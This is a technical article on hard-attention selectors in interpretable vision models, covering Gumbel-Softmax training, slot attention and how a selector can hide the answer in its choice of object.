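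Annealing too fast can ruin training. Macfarlane and colleagues lowered one temperature from 8 to 0.5 and another from 2 to 0.5, and varied only how long this took. In runs of 100,000 steps on the list-shifting task, accuracy was 0% when annealing took 1,000 steps, 41% when it took 5,000, and 100% when it took 10,000 or more. The tested shifts were the same sizes as those in training, so the fast schedules failed even on familiar problems. But annealing isn't always necessary. Jang and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 1 for one of their tasks, and Maddison and colleagues kept all their temperatures fixed.

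### Selectors that settle early

A selector can also settle on one item before it has tried the others enough. The *Gumbel Softmax* post describes how this might happen. If the network tries an object that turns out to be a reasonable choice, the gradient may favour an output closer to that object's vector alone, which sharpens the choice even if another object would have been better. Noise helps by making the network keep trying the alternatives. The post presents this as a personal view, without experiments.

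The shrinking gradient makes a premature choice hard to undo. *GSQ* (2026) uses Gumbel-Softmax to choose low-precision values for the weights of language models. It shows that the gradient reaching the selector can become negligible as the relaxed selection weights approach one-hot, even when a different choice would reduce the predictor's error. Switching to an optimiser less sensitive to the size of the gradient raised average accuracy from 61.84 to 65.54.

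The best recent evidence that the sampling matters comes from an ablation by Macfarlane and colleagues, who removed components of their network one at a time. They tested it on problems unlike those in training, such as shifts of six to ten places after training on one to five. The full network averaged 97% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76% without Gumbel sampling in the part that writes the program, and to 5% without it in the part that runs the program. The researchers suggest that the writing part can still learn fairly sharp choices without the sampling. The tasks were synthetic, had no images and tested generalisation, so the result doesn't show that the sampling helps a selector find better evidence.

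If a selector settled on kettles in its first thousand training steps and the predictor then learned to rely on them, the recorded pick still correctly shows what the predictor received. But the kettle may not have been the best evidence in the picture. Retraining the model a few times from different starting points and comparing the picks would show how much the choice depended on chance.

### The relaxation gap

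The relaxation gap, which many papers call the discretization gap, is the difference in behaviour between the smooth model used in training and the discrete model used afterwards. Maddison and colleagues explain that one cause is the extra information relaxed weights can carry. A choice among n items carries at most log₂(n) bits, or about 1.6 bits for the kettle, knife and cloth, but relaxed weights are real numbers and can carry far more. If the predictor comes to rely on the difference between a weight of 0.62 and one of 0.70, rounding both to 1 removes information that it needs.

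To avoid this, they give a cautious rule of keeping the temperature at or below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three objects, 0.125 for nine patches and about 0.004 for 256 patches. At 0.004, the gradients would be very erratic. In practice, people use much higher temperatures and test whether the model still works after rounding.

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers built out of logic gates. Each neuron must end up with one of 16 gates, such as AND or OR, which is mathematically the same problem as selecting one of 16 objects. The standard method trains with a softmax blend of all the gates and takes the argmax afterwards. The paper reports that this last step lowers accuracy by about 3% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and that 49.81% of the neurons hadn't settled on a gate by the end of training. Gumbel noise with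 straight-through training reduced the drop in accuracy by 98% and left no neuron unsettled. Using the noise without the straight-through step made training slightly faster, but the drop was larger.

Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 1 (57.8%) and almost as high at 0.25 (57.3%), but the network got close to its best in less than half as many steps at 0.25 (440,000 against 918,000). Accuracy fell to 54.7% at the lowest temperature, 0.01, and to 49.0% at the highest, 2. The discretization gap was small at every temperature, presumably because the straight-through step had the network using discrete gates throughout training.

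Straight-through training doesn't always give the smallest gap. *PEML* (2026), which searches for ways to adapt a language model to several text tasks, measured a gap of 1.1 points with straight-through training, 0.6 with Gumbel-Softmax and 0.7 with plain softmax followed by argmax. Plain softmax had a higher final score than Gumbel-Softmax, 90.1 against 89.2. Researchers have also measured the gap in Transformer Programs, which are text models built from discrete choices.

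Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that the gap between the smooth and discrete networks can do harm even when the weights are nearly one-hot. Suppose 1,000 neurons each put a weight of 0.99 on "output 0" and 0.01 on "output 1", and the correct total of their outputs is 10. The smooth network gets this total exactly right, since 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Argmax then sets every neuron to 0, so the discrete network's total is 0. The example depends on small errors adding up across many neurons, so it applies less to a model with a single selector than to one that makes hundreds of choices per image.

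In Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10, how undecided a neuron was correlated only weakly (0.02 to 0.45, depending on the layer) with how much the error changed when that neuron became discrete. Making the choices discrete before the end of training helped, because the rest of the network could then adapt. Fixing every gate at once and then continuing to train gave 66.41% accuracy, compared with 64.63% when argmax was applied only at the end. Two other networks gained 1.2 and 1.6 points.

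These studies compare accuracy, which can hide a large change in behaviour. A smooth and a discrete model that are each right on 90% of images could disagree on as many as 20% of them. Running both versions on the same images and counting how often the answer changes would be more useful for an audit. If the smooth version is much more accurate, engineers may also be tempted to deploy it, and a one-hot record would then be false because the model no longer picks a single item.

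### Other ways to train a choice

REINFORCE needs no relaxation. The predictor receives one real object in every training step, so there is no relaxation gap and the record has the same form before and after deployment. However, its gradients are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of items. When Jang and colleagues trained networks to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit, the error was 73.1 with REINFORCE, 59.7 with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and 59.0 with plain Gumbel-Softmax. Maddison and colleagues compared their own method with a stronger variant of REINFORCE. Their method usually did better when the layers were non-linear, but the REINFORCE variant did better when they were linear.

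Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE) also passes on a discrete choice in training, but it gets its gradient by choosing twice. In the worked draw, the noisy scores are −0.31 for the kettle and 0.30 for the knife, so the knife wins. Suppose the error would fall if the output moved from the knife towards the kettle. IMLE then raises the kettle's score and lowers the knife's, say by 0.5 each, and chooses again with the same noise. The kettle now wins by 0.19 to −0.20, and the difference between the two picks gives a gradient that trains the selector to score the kettle higher and the knife lower. If the scores moved by only 0.1, the knife would win both times and the selector would get no gradient. AIMLE, the adaptive version, adjusts the size of this change during training. Both methods leave a record of actual picks but don't explain why the selector made them.

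Some tasks need several items. Gumbel top-k adds the same noise as before to each item's score and keeps the k items with the largest sums. With k = 2, the draw in the worked example keeps the knife and the kettle. This is equivalent to drawing items one after another without putting them back. SIMPLE, another method for choosing exactly k items, passes a discrete set to the rest of the model and computes the gradient from the exact probability that each item belongs to the set. When k is 1, these are the softmax probabilities.

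*Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography…* (Jeon, Brown-Mulry and colleagues, 2026) uses Gumbel top-k to choose 15 of 256 overlapping patches from a breast X-ray. The selector works from a shrunken copy of the whole image, and a second network examines the chosen patches at high resolution. A doctor can look at 15 patches far more easily than at 256, but the model averages the 15 vectors equally, so the list doesn't show which patch, if any, raised the suspicion of cancer. The temperature stops at 2/3 during training, and without a straight-through step, each training "patch" is a weighted mixture of pixels from all 256 places.

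Sparsemax and entmax avoid sampling altogether. Both replace softmax with a function that can give exact zeros. Sparsemax finds the set of weights, none negative and all summing to one, that is closest to the raw scores. In practice, it subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets anything negative to zero. Entmax is a family of functions with a setting α, where α = 1 gives softmax, α = 2 gives sparsemax and the values between give intermediate results. If the raw scores are the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are:

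| | Kettle | Knife | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Entmax (α = 1.5) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| One-hot argmax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are calculated the same way in training and in use, without noise, so there is no relaxation gap and anyone can reproduce the record. The cloth's weight is zero, so its vector adds nothing to the blend. But the kettle and the knife still share the weight, and as with softmax, the knife could contribute more to the answer than you would expect from its weight of 0.15. An item with a weight of zero also gets no gradient through the attention weights, so a sparse selector can settle early too.

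## How an image becomes objects, and models that choose among them

A record such as "knife" is only as reliable as the list of objects the selector chose from. If an earlier stage missed the knife, or put the knife and the cloth into one vector, a reader could not detect the error from the one-hot weights.

Models get their lists of objects in several ways. An object detector, like the one Anderson and colleagues used, learns from photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. It names each region it finds, but only with names from its training data. In an annotated scene graph, people have written down the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them ("knife, next to, kettle"), and the model works from that description instead of the pixels. Both approaches need a lot of human labelling. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric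 Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that much research therefore tries to learn objects from unlabelled images. The best-known tool for this is slot attention.

### Slot attention, step by step

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention in 2020. Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, describe it in detail. It works as follows:

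1. A network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, say one per patch, and adds a code for each one's position. Each vector gives a key and a value, as in ordinary attention.
2. The module creates a fixed number of slots, which start as random vectors. Each slot gives a query.
3. For each patch, the module compares the patch's key with the queries of all the slots. Softmax turns these scores into shares that sum to one across the slots.
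4. For each slot, the module divides the slot's shares by their total, so that they sum to one across the patches. It uses the results as weights to average the patch values.
5. A small recurrent network updates each slot with its average. The module then goes back to step 3 with new queries, usually for three rounds in all.

With key kᵢ and value vᵢ for patch i, query qₛ for slot s and d numbers in each key, the formulas are:

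share: aᵢₛ = exp(kᵢ·qₛ / √d) / Σₜ exp(kᵢ·qₜ / √d)

weight: wᵢₛ = aᵢₛ / Σⱼ aⱼₛ

update for slot s = Σᵢ wᵢₛvᵢ

Slot attention differs from ordinary attention mainly in that the first sum runs over slots instead of patches. Two queries in ordinary attention can both put nearly all their weight on the same patch, but a slot can get a larger share of a patch only if the other slots get less. This competition pushes the slots to describe different parts of the image.

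In training, a decoder turns each slot back into a partial image, with a mask that sets where that part belongs, and combines the parts into a full picture. The model learns by making this picture more like the original. Neither this training nor the competition between slots specifies what an object is, so the model may learn a grouping that reconstructs the image well but that a person wouldn't choose.

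Slot attention is itself soft. Softmax gives every slot a share above zero of every patch, so a hard selector that picks one slot still gets a blend of all the patches. Suppose that the knife's slot gets a share of 0.80 of the patch below the centre, which shows most of the knife. It also gets 0.15 of the centre patch, 0.15 of the patch to its right, and 0.025 of each of the other six. Dividing these shares by their sum, 1.25, gives weights of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12, and 0.02 for each of the other six. The cloth lies in the centre patch and the patch to its right, so 24% of the weight in the "knife" vector comes from patches that show the cloth, even though a one-hot choice of this slot excludes the cloth's slot.

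Pictures in papers usually colour each pixel according to the slot with the largest share, so the objects have clean outlines even though their vectors overlap.

Information can also spread between patches before the slots form. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (Fan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) builds its slots from the final layer of a vision transformer, where each patch's vector can contain information from elsewhere in the image. Even a slot built only from the knife patch could therefore describe the cloth. An auditor could test for this by painting the cloth out of the photograph and measuring how much the knife's vector changes.

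The slots also have no fixed order. They start from random vectors, so the knife may be slot 2 in one run and slot 5 in the next, and the contents of the slots can change too. To address this, Say Eren and colleagues made the starting vectors repeatable and sorted the slots by their position in the image. On a task of finding the missing member of a set of three, accuracy was 84.43% with both measures, 75.48% with random starts and 56.28% without the sorting. An auditor can't reliably tell what "object 2" refers to unless the log also stores that slot's mask.

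### Dropping slots with Gumbel-Softmax

Ordinary slot attention uses the same number of slots for every image. If there are too few, objects share a slot, and if there are too many, one object is split across several. Fan and colleagues start with at least as many slots as any image should need and let the model drop some of them. A small network gives each slot a probability of being kept, and straight-through Gumbel-Softmax turns that probability into a decision of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). Each slot gets its own decision, so the model can keep any number of them. These decisions determine which objects the model represents, but they don't show which object explains an answer.

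Without a penalty for keeping slots, the model would keep them all, because more slots give a better reconstruction. The training objective therefore adds a penalty of λ times the expected number of slots kept. The value of λ strongly affects what counts as an object. In tests on MOVi-E, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to 23 objects, a λ of 0.01 gave results close to those of a model that kept all 24 slots, while a λ of 1 merged the whole picture into a single group.

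Fan and colleagues also tried a soft version, which multiplies each slot's mask by its keep probability instead of by 1 or 0. They scored both versions with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well the model's grouping of pixels matches the true objects (100 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance). The hard version scored 75.30. The soft one scored 61.76, about the same as a model that never dropped a slot (61.98).

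The soft version fails because it can avoid the penalty without dropping anything. After applying the keep values zₛ to the masks mₛ, the model rescales the masks:

new mask for slot s = zₛmₛ / Σₜ zₜmₜ

If all 24 keep values are 0.01, the expected number of slots falls from 24 to 0.24 and the penalty almost disappears. But the factor of 0.01 cancels out of the fraction, so the masks don't change. With values of exactly 0 or 1, the model has to remove a slot to reduce the penalty. This is a good argument for hard selection in this setting, but the soft version also has no Gumbel noise, so the comparison changes two things at once. The soft version's masks fit the objects slightly better on one measure, scoring 31.31 against the hard version's 29.47.

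A further test shows that a slot can still affect the output after its vector is set to zero. When Fan and colleagues zeroed the dropped slots' vectors instead of their masks, the decoder still produced a mask for each zero vector, and those masks affected the picture. The model put all the pixels into one group, and its ARI was 0.00. Anyone who checks a hard selector should therefore confirm that an item with a weight of zero has no influence on the output.

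### Missed, merged and split objects

How well the model finds objects depends heavily on the images. The adaptive model of Fan and colleagues had an ARI of 97.65 on CLEVR10, which shows simple geometric shapes, and 75.59 on MOVi-C, which places scanned objects in realistic backgrounds. COCO, a set of everyday photographs, is closer to what most kitchens look like than CLEVR10 is, but the model scored 39.00 on it and correctly located at least one object in only 47.76% of the photographs. The best model with a fixed number of slots did slightly better on COCO, with an ARI of 41.89 and at least one object correctly located in 50.81% of photographs. The COCO scores are low partly because the human labels are incomplete, so some sensible groupings count as errors.

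Models are most likely to miss small, crowded objects. The adaptive model misses more of them than a model that keeps all its slots, because it produces fewer masks. In a test on MOVi-C, a classifier that used the kept slots to name the objects in each scene found 59% of them, and 63% of its answers were right. With all 11 slots it found 78%, but only 44% of its answers were right, since many slots duplicated the same object. If a model had no slot for the knife, a selector could not choose it, and the record might be "kettle" even though the knife made the kitchen unsafe.

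Merging is harder to notice. On CLEVR10, the adaptive model merged the background, including shadows, into the nearest objects instead of giving it a separate slot. Vakhitov and colleagues report that in robot tasks their slot models sometimes put the cube that the robot had to move into the same slot as the background. People can see such an error in an outline around the slot, but not in a log entry containing only the word "cube".

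Splitting an object into several slots often reflects real ambiguity about what counts as one object. In one COCO photograph, the adaptive model gave a girl's head, T-shirt and glove separate slots. Each region made sense, but people had labelled the whole girl "person". A model might also divide a knife into a blade and a handle. If the selector picked the handle, an auditor might reasonably conclude that the model had overlooked the dangerous part, although the handle's vector could also describe the blade.

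Human labels avoid some of these errors but introduce others. Scene graphs can omit objects or misname them, and a person reading the explanation may see only what the graph records.

### Choosing objects to answer a question

*Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) is the study closest to this comparison. Its system answers questions about photographs from GQA, a dataset with annotated scene graphs. The system receives the question and the graph, but not the pixels. It turns the words for each object into a vector and scores the object by the dot product of that vector with a vector for the question. A sampler then keeps a fixed number of objects, from two to six depending on the experiment. The system removes the other objects and their connections, and predicts the answer from what is left. The choice is hard but not one-hot,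 since the sampler keeps more than one object. For the question "What is next to the kettle?", the system might keep "kettle" and "knife", and a reader would see those two highlighted in the graph.

Tilli and Vu compared four ways to train such a choice: IMLE, its adaptive version AIMLE, SIMPLE, and a straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax extended to several items. The Gumbel version reached only 30.61% accuracy, and they dropped it from the rest of the study. They suggest that bias and variance from the relaxation may have made it less precise, but they didn't test this. Gumbel methods have trained selectors successfully elsewhere, so this result for one variant on one task is weak evidence against the whole approach.

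The table gives the results for the other three. "Answer word" is how often the kept objects included the correct answer. "Question words" is the average share of the question's words that appeared among the kept objects.

| | AIMLE | SIMPLE | IMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.34% | 91.05% | 81.13% |
| Answer word | 92.66% | 84.47% | 65.15% |
| Question words | 80.86% | 73.56% | 72.88% |
| People preferred it | 226 | 200 | 181 |
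| People saw no difference | 339 | 257 | 350 |
| People preferred the other | 155 | 263 | 189 |
| Preference score | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

A system that kept the whole graph had an accuracy of 92.14%, so AIMLE and SIMPLE lost little or no accuracy by selecting only a few objects. These figures are averages over different training settings, and some methods were much more sensitive to the settings than others. IMLE's accuracy ranged from 68.35% to 92.39%, while AIMLE's never fell below 91%. The high accuracies also depend on the human-made graphs. A system that had to find the objects itself would also be affected by the errors described above.

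For the human evaluation, Tilli and Vu recruited 60 people online and gave each of them 18 pairs of explanations, for a total of 1,080 comparisons. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the system's answer, the correct answer and two copies of the graph, each with a different set of kept objects in green. The two sets were always the same size. Participants chose the set that better captured what was needed to answer the question, or said that neither was better.

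AIMLE ranked first, although 44% of all the comparisons were ties. The order of SIMPLE and IMLE is doubtful because it depends on how ties are counted. Tilli and Vu fitted a statistical model that counted each tie as a sixth of a win, and it ranked SIMPLE above IMLE. But SIMPLE won 200 comparisons and lost 263, while IMLE won 181 and lost 189, so IMLE would rank higher if a tie counted as half a win.

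Tilli and Vu conclude that their two word-matching measures predict what people prefer. Both measures put the three methods in the same order as the preference scores. However, a random ranking of three methods would match that order one time in six, and here the match depends on how one counts ties.

The study doesn't show whether hard attention is easier to check than soft attention, because it had no soft-attention baseline. The closest substitute, the system without selection, wasn't part of the human evaluation. The participants also already knew the system's answer when they gave their preferences, so the test couldn't measure whether the green objects helped them predict it. A set of objects that contains the answer word is likely to look convincing, so the results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

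### Game agents that choose regions

Agents that play video games allow a closer comparison between patches and objects. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that divides each frame into 529 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, picks ten and passes only their coordinates to a controller. Pinto and Tavares replaced the patches with proto-objects, the regions of uniform colour described earlier, and passed on the coordinates of one. A frame has only about 11 to 13 proto-objects. The attention component describes each with 11 numbers for features such as colour, position, area and width, instead of the 147 pixel values in a patch.

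The comparison used two games. In Car Racing, the agent drives around a track seen from above, and a score over 900 counts as solving the game. In Doom Take Cover, the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for each moment it survives. The Doom comparison also included a larger proto-object agent that picked ten regions.

| | Patches, ten picks | Proto-objects, one pick | Proto-objects, ten picks |
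|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | 3,667 | 1,406 | 2,671 |
| Car Racing score | 889 | 910 | – |
| Doom Take Cover score | 959 | 931 | 1,193 |
| Training time, Car Racing | 97 hours | 36.5 hours | – |
| Training time, Doom Take Cover | 85.5 hours | 33 hours | 55 hours |

The patch agent's figures come from a new training run with half the original number of generations and half the population, so they may understate what it can do. The difference between 959 and 931 in Doom is well within the margin of error. The two agents with ten picks give the fairest comparison of proto-objects and patches, because both use hard attention and pass on the same number of items. The proto-object agent did clearly better, though it also had extra image-processing layers.

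A person can inspect the highlighted region in each frame. In Car Racing, the agent usually picks the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie in the direction of the next turn. This is easy to follow and suggests a simple strategy. In Doom, the agent that picks only one region highlights the monster furthest to the right and moves rhythmically from side to side. It ignores the fireballs, which works because the monsters aim at the agent's current position.

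The patch agent highlights fireballs and walls in the same game, so a viewer would probably conclude that it watches the fireballs and dodges them. Since it scores no better, Pinto and Tavares suspect that its controller may also rely on regular movement and ignore the fireballs' coordinates. If so, the highlights accurately show what reached the controller but are misleading about why the agent moved. One could test this by changing the fireballs' coordinates and checking whether the agent's movement changes.

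The one-pick agent can also lose objects before it chooses among them. In Pinto and Tavares's example, an early step reduces the image to eight colours, which removes the fireballs, so the selector never receives them as options. Only a record of all the regions, not just the chosen one, would reveal this. The comparison of the two agents measures scores, size and training time, but doesn't test either agent's highlights with users.

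### Systems that reason over slots

Several recent systems use slots as the items in a visible chain of reasoning. Most of them work with computer-generated images, where objects are relatively easy to find.

*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) uses two software agents to classify an image. They take turns picking a slot and naming a class, and stop when they agree and are both more than 70% confident. Each agent's classifier receives only the slots picked so far, plus each slot's number, but the part that picks the slots receives all of them from the start. A reader can follow the sequence of objects and see how each agent's answer changed, but can't see why an agent picked a particular object. The slot numbers might also give the classifier information that isn't in the slots themselves.

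Teoh and colleagues tested the system, called OCEAN, on CLEVR-Hans, a set of images of geometric shapes in which a rule defines each class. One rule is that the image contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images the large cube is always grey, but in the test images it can be any colour, so a model that learned "grey" instead of the rule will do badly. On the version with seven classes, the agents picked about three objects per image and were right on 70.15% of the test images, compared with 86.66% for a classifier with access to every slot. On the version with three classes, the gap was wider, with 52.58% for the agents and 85.60% for the classifier. Teoh and colleagues attribute the agents' lower accuracy mainly to their seeing only part of the image, and partly to slots that mix up colour, size and shape. On another dataset, 21.61% of the agents' picks were empty slots.

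OCEAN is the only slot system described here with some evidence from people. Participants tried to guess the model's answer from the explanation alone, which is a form of forward simulation. They guessed correctly every time on both datasets with OCEAN. They did less well overall with methods that mark important regions of the image after the model has made its decision. With LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes, they were right 92% of the time on one dataset and 100% on the other. With Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from gradients, the figures were 73% and 96%. Participants rated OCEAN 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for LIME and 3.8 for Grad-CAM.

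This is encouraging, but Teoh and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and LIME did equally well on the seven-class images. The study also had no group without an explanation. Most of the explanations were drawn over the image, so some participants may have worked out the class from the picture itself. The methods explained different models, and none of the explanations was a soft attention map.

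de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, turn every slot into named attributes, such as "large metal cube", and then decide the class through a debate between past cases. Suppose the default answer is class 0. A past case with a large cylinder belongs to another class, so it counts against the default. A more specific case with a large cylinder and a large cube belongs to class 0, so it defeats the previous one. If the new image contains both objects, the default stands. A case that includes an object missing from the new image drops out as irrelevant.

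A person can inspect the attributes and every step of the debate, and could correct either. On the three-class test images, the system was right 75.13% of the time, compared with 52.97% for an ordinary classifier that used slots and 82.43% for a less transparent model that applied a transformer to object descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found 85.60% for a classifier similar to the ordinary one on the same dataset, so it is unwise to compare accuracies between the two papers. On a seven-class version with one class removed, the system was right 62.87% of the time and the transformer model 91.29%.

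The largest debates drew on more than 900 cases, and de Olim Gaul and colleagues acknowledge that people find large debates hard to interpret. They reduce the number of cases by replacing each group of similar ones with the group's centre, so a "past case" may not match any picture a reader could look up. They didn't test the explanations on people.

COMET, the planning system of Vakhitov and colleagues, uses soft attention over objects with a second set of soft weights. It keeps every slot and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the attention from the decision to each object by that object's score and rescales the results. If the attention weights for the kettle, knife and cloth were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and their scores were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the new weights would be about 0.06, 0.67 and 0.28, ignoring the decision vector's weight on itself.

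The system can display each object's score, and in simple scenes the target object tends to get a high one. Vakhitov and colleagues say that these "causality scores" are learned relevance weights, not independently identified causal effects. The slots exchange information in a transformer before they get their scores, so a score may not be about one object alone. The experiments measure how well agents learn to play games and move objects, and the system does better on average than rival methods early in training. They don't test whether the causality scores help anyone understand the agent.

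At the other extreme, Say Eren and colleagues make all the reasoning after the slots discrete. Their system converts each number in a slot into yes-or-no bits that record whether it exceeds each of a set of thresholds. Small look-up tables then compare matching bits from each pair of objects, further tables combine the results, and the system scores an answer by counting the ones in the final output. After training on only 5 of 100 objects, it judged whether two objects were the same with 98.59% accuracy, compared with 87.95% for the best rival.

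Anyone could check a two-input table by hand, because it has only four entries, but interpreting the entries is much harder because the bits come from unnamed numbers in a slot. Instead of asking people to interpret the tables, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover properties of the puzzle from the system's internal bits. A probe on one layer identified the direction in which a rule applied with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% when the tables and their connections were random. The layer contains information about the rule, but a person reading the tables might not find it.

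A record in plain words can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a system that estimates, for each slot, how likely it is to be an object and how likely each possible name is. A logic program that people supply then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give each answer. In one task, the images show up to three handwritten digits, and the only training label is their sum. On new combinations of digits, the system gave the right sum 90.00% of the time, but its accuracy on the objects was 65.46%.

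A system can label a 3 and a 4 as 2 and 5 and still get the sum right, and training on sums alone doesn't directly penalize the mistake. Similarly, if a knife or a hot kettle made the kitchen unsafe, a model trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels could mistake the kettle for a knife and still classify the kitchen correctly. Colamonaco and colleagues could measure such errors because they knew the true digits. An auditor who has only the final labels would need to check the object names against the pictures.

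## What a one-hot choice proves, and how it can hide the answer

With a one-hot choice, the predictor receives only the chosen object's vector. If the selector picks the knife, the model multiplies the knife's vector by 1 and the vectors for the kettle and the cloth by 0. We could replace the kettle's vector with a banana's, and the label would stay the same as long as the selector still picked the knife. This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds for every image and needs no experiment.

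The guarantee holds only if the deployed model uses the one-hot weights and the predictor has no other route to the image, such as the average of all the vectors in the captioning model of Xu and colleagues. Even then, the knife's vector may also describe part of the cloth.

Even when a model meets these conditions, a lot depends on the words "as long as the selector still picked the knife". For a scene x, the model computes:

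k = s(x), label = f(vₖ)

The predictor f uses only vₖ, the vector of the chosen object (number k), but the selector s uses the whole scene to choose that object. If someone takes the cloth away, the selector might switch from the knife to the kettle and the label might change to "safe", even though the predictor never received the cloth's vector. The record "knife" therefore doesn't prove that the cloth was irrelevant or show why the selector chose the knife.

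### Sending the answer through the choice

In the worst case, called encoding, the selector computes the answer and passes it to the predictor through its choice of object. Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten classes, and each photograph contains ten objects in a numbered list. The selector picks object 1 for class 1, object 2 for class 2, and so on. If the predictor can recover the object's number from its input, it can output the right class without using the object's appearance. A choice among ten objects carries up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, which is exactly enough to identify one of ten classes.

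The kitchen model has only two labels, so one bit is enough to encode its answer. It could choose "knife" to mean "unsafe" and "kettle" to mean "safe", and the records would look convincing.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that trained models can hide the answer in their choice of input. They tested L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together using Gumbel-Softmax. With only one pixel selected from each 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, L2X still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. No single pixel's brightness can distinguish ten digits that well. The predictor received the image with all the other pixels blanked out, so it could tell where the chosen pixel was, and the selector had learned to use that location as a code for the digit.

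They also proved that this kind of training can reward encoding. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the training objective penalises each extra feature the selector keeps. Under those conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and then encodes the class in its choice of which feature to keep. Keeping more features would increase the penalty without making the answer more accurate.

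The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. But a one-hot selector doesn't need the penalty, because its design already limits it to one item. It can also pass on less information through its choice than a sparse selector can. With ten objects, a one-hot selector has 10 options, or about 3.3 bits, while a selector that can keep any subset has 1,024 options, or 10 bits.

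### Evidence that decides which evidence matters

A less obvious failure involves control-flow features, which determine what other features matter. Suppose the hob has an indicator light. If the light is on, the kitchen is unsafe when the cloth is on the hob. If the light is off, only the position of the knife matters. The selector can check the light and pass on the cloth if it is on or the knife if it is off. The predictor then uses that object to predict the label, and the choice of object also indicates whether the light is on. The record never shows the light, even though the light helped to determine the label.

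Jethani and colleagues give an example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, images of the heart help predict the risk of death, but when the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A record that lists only the X-ray leaves out the troponin level, which is the reason the X-ray mattered. Troponin is a control-flow feature here, because it determines which other features are useful. The paper's second lemma shows that if each branch uses a different set of features, joint training with a penalty on extra features favours leaving the control-flow feature out.

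One test of this used synthetic data with eleven numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the label, so the eleventh should always have been selected. L2X selected it in 24–62% of cases, depending on the dataset. INVASE, which decides separately whether to keep each feature and penalises the number kept, selected it in 38–47%.

The vision experiment closest to a one-hot choice is in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024). They built images from four patches, two of plain colour on the left and two of animals on the right. If the top-left patch was blue, the label depended on whether the top-right animal was a dog. If it was red, the label depended on the bottom-right animal. They then trained a selector to choose one patch. On the whole dataset, it chose the animal that determined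 the label and never the colour. Someone reading the record would correctly learn which animal determined the label, but not why the other animal didn't count.

This selector came from REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent encoding. Part of the problem is that a single pick can't include both the colour and the animal, but allowing more picks doesn't always help. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list all the words it used. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

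### Testing the choice with a separate predictor

One way to detect encoding is to give the chosen items to a second predictor that never learned the code. EVAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains such a predictor on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being blanked out. The blanks are random, so their pattern carries no information about the label, and the predictor has to rely on the values it receives. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that a second predictor trained on the selector's own choices could learn the code too, and so fail to detect the encoding.

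On the handwritten digits, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to chance, about 10% for ten digits. The exact figure deserves little weight because EVAL-X trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and almost never on images with only one. An evaluator for a one-hot object selector should train on scenes with one random object visible.

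REAL-X builds the same idea into training. Its predictor learns only from random selections, and its selector learns to choose features that help that predictor. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together. The gap between 56.9% and 86.7% therefore suggests that training the predictor separately made the difference. REAL-X also selected the control-flow number every time on the synthetic data.

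A drawback of REAL-X is that its predictor must handle any combination of features, most of which it will never receive in use. On the synthetic data, 3–11% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1–3% for INVASE. Its accuracy on digits was 93.8%, four points below that of the network that received every pixel.

Jethani and colleagues then compared the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X were right at least 73% of the time with their own predictors but only 52–54% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists looked at the regions each method selected in 50 X-rays, in random order, and ranked the methods by whether the selection gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

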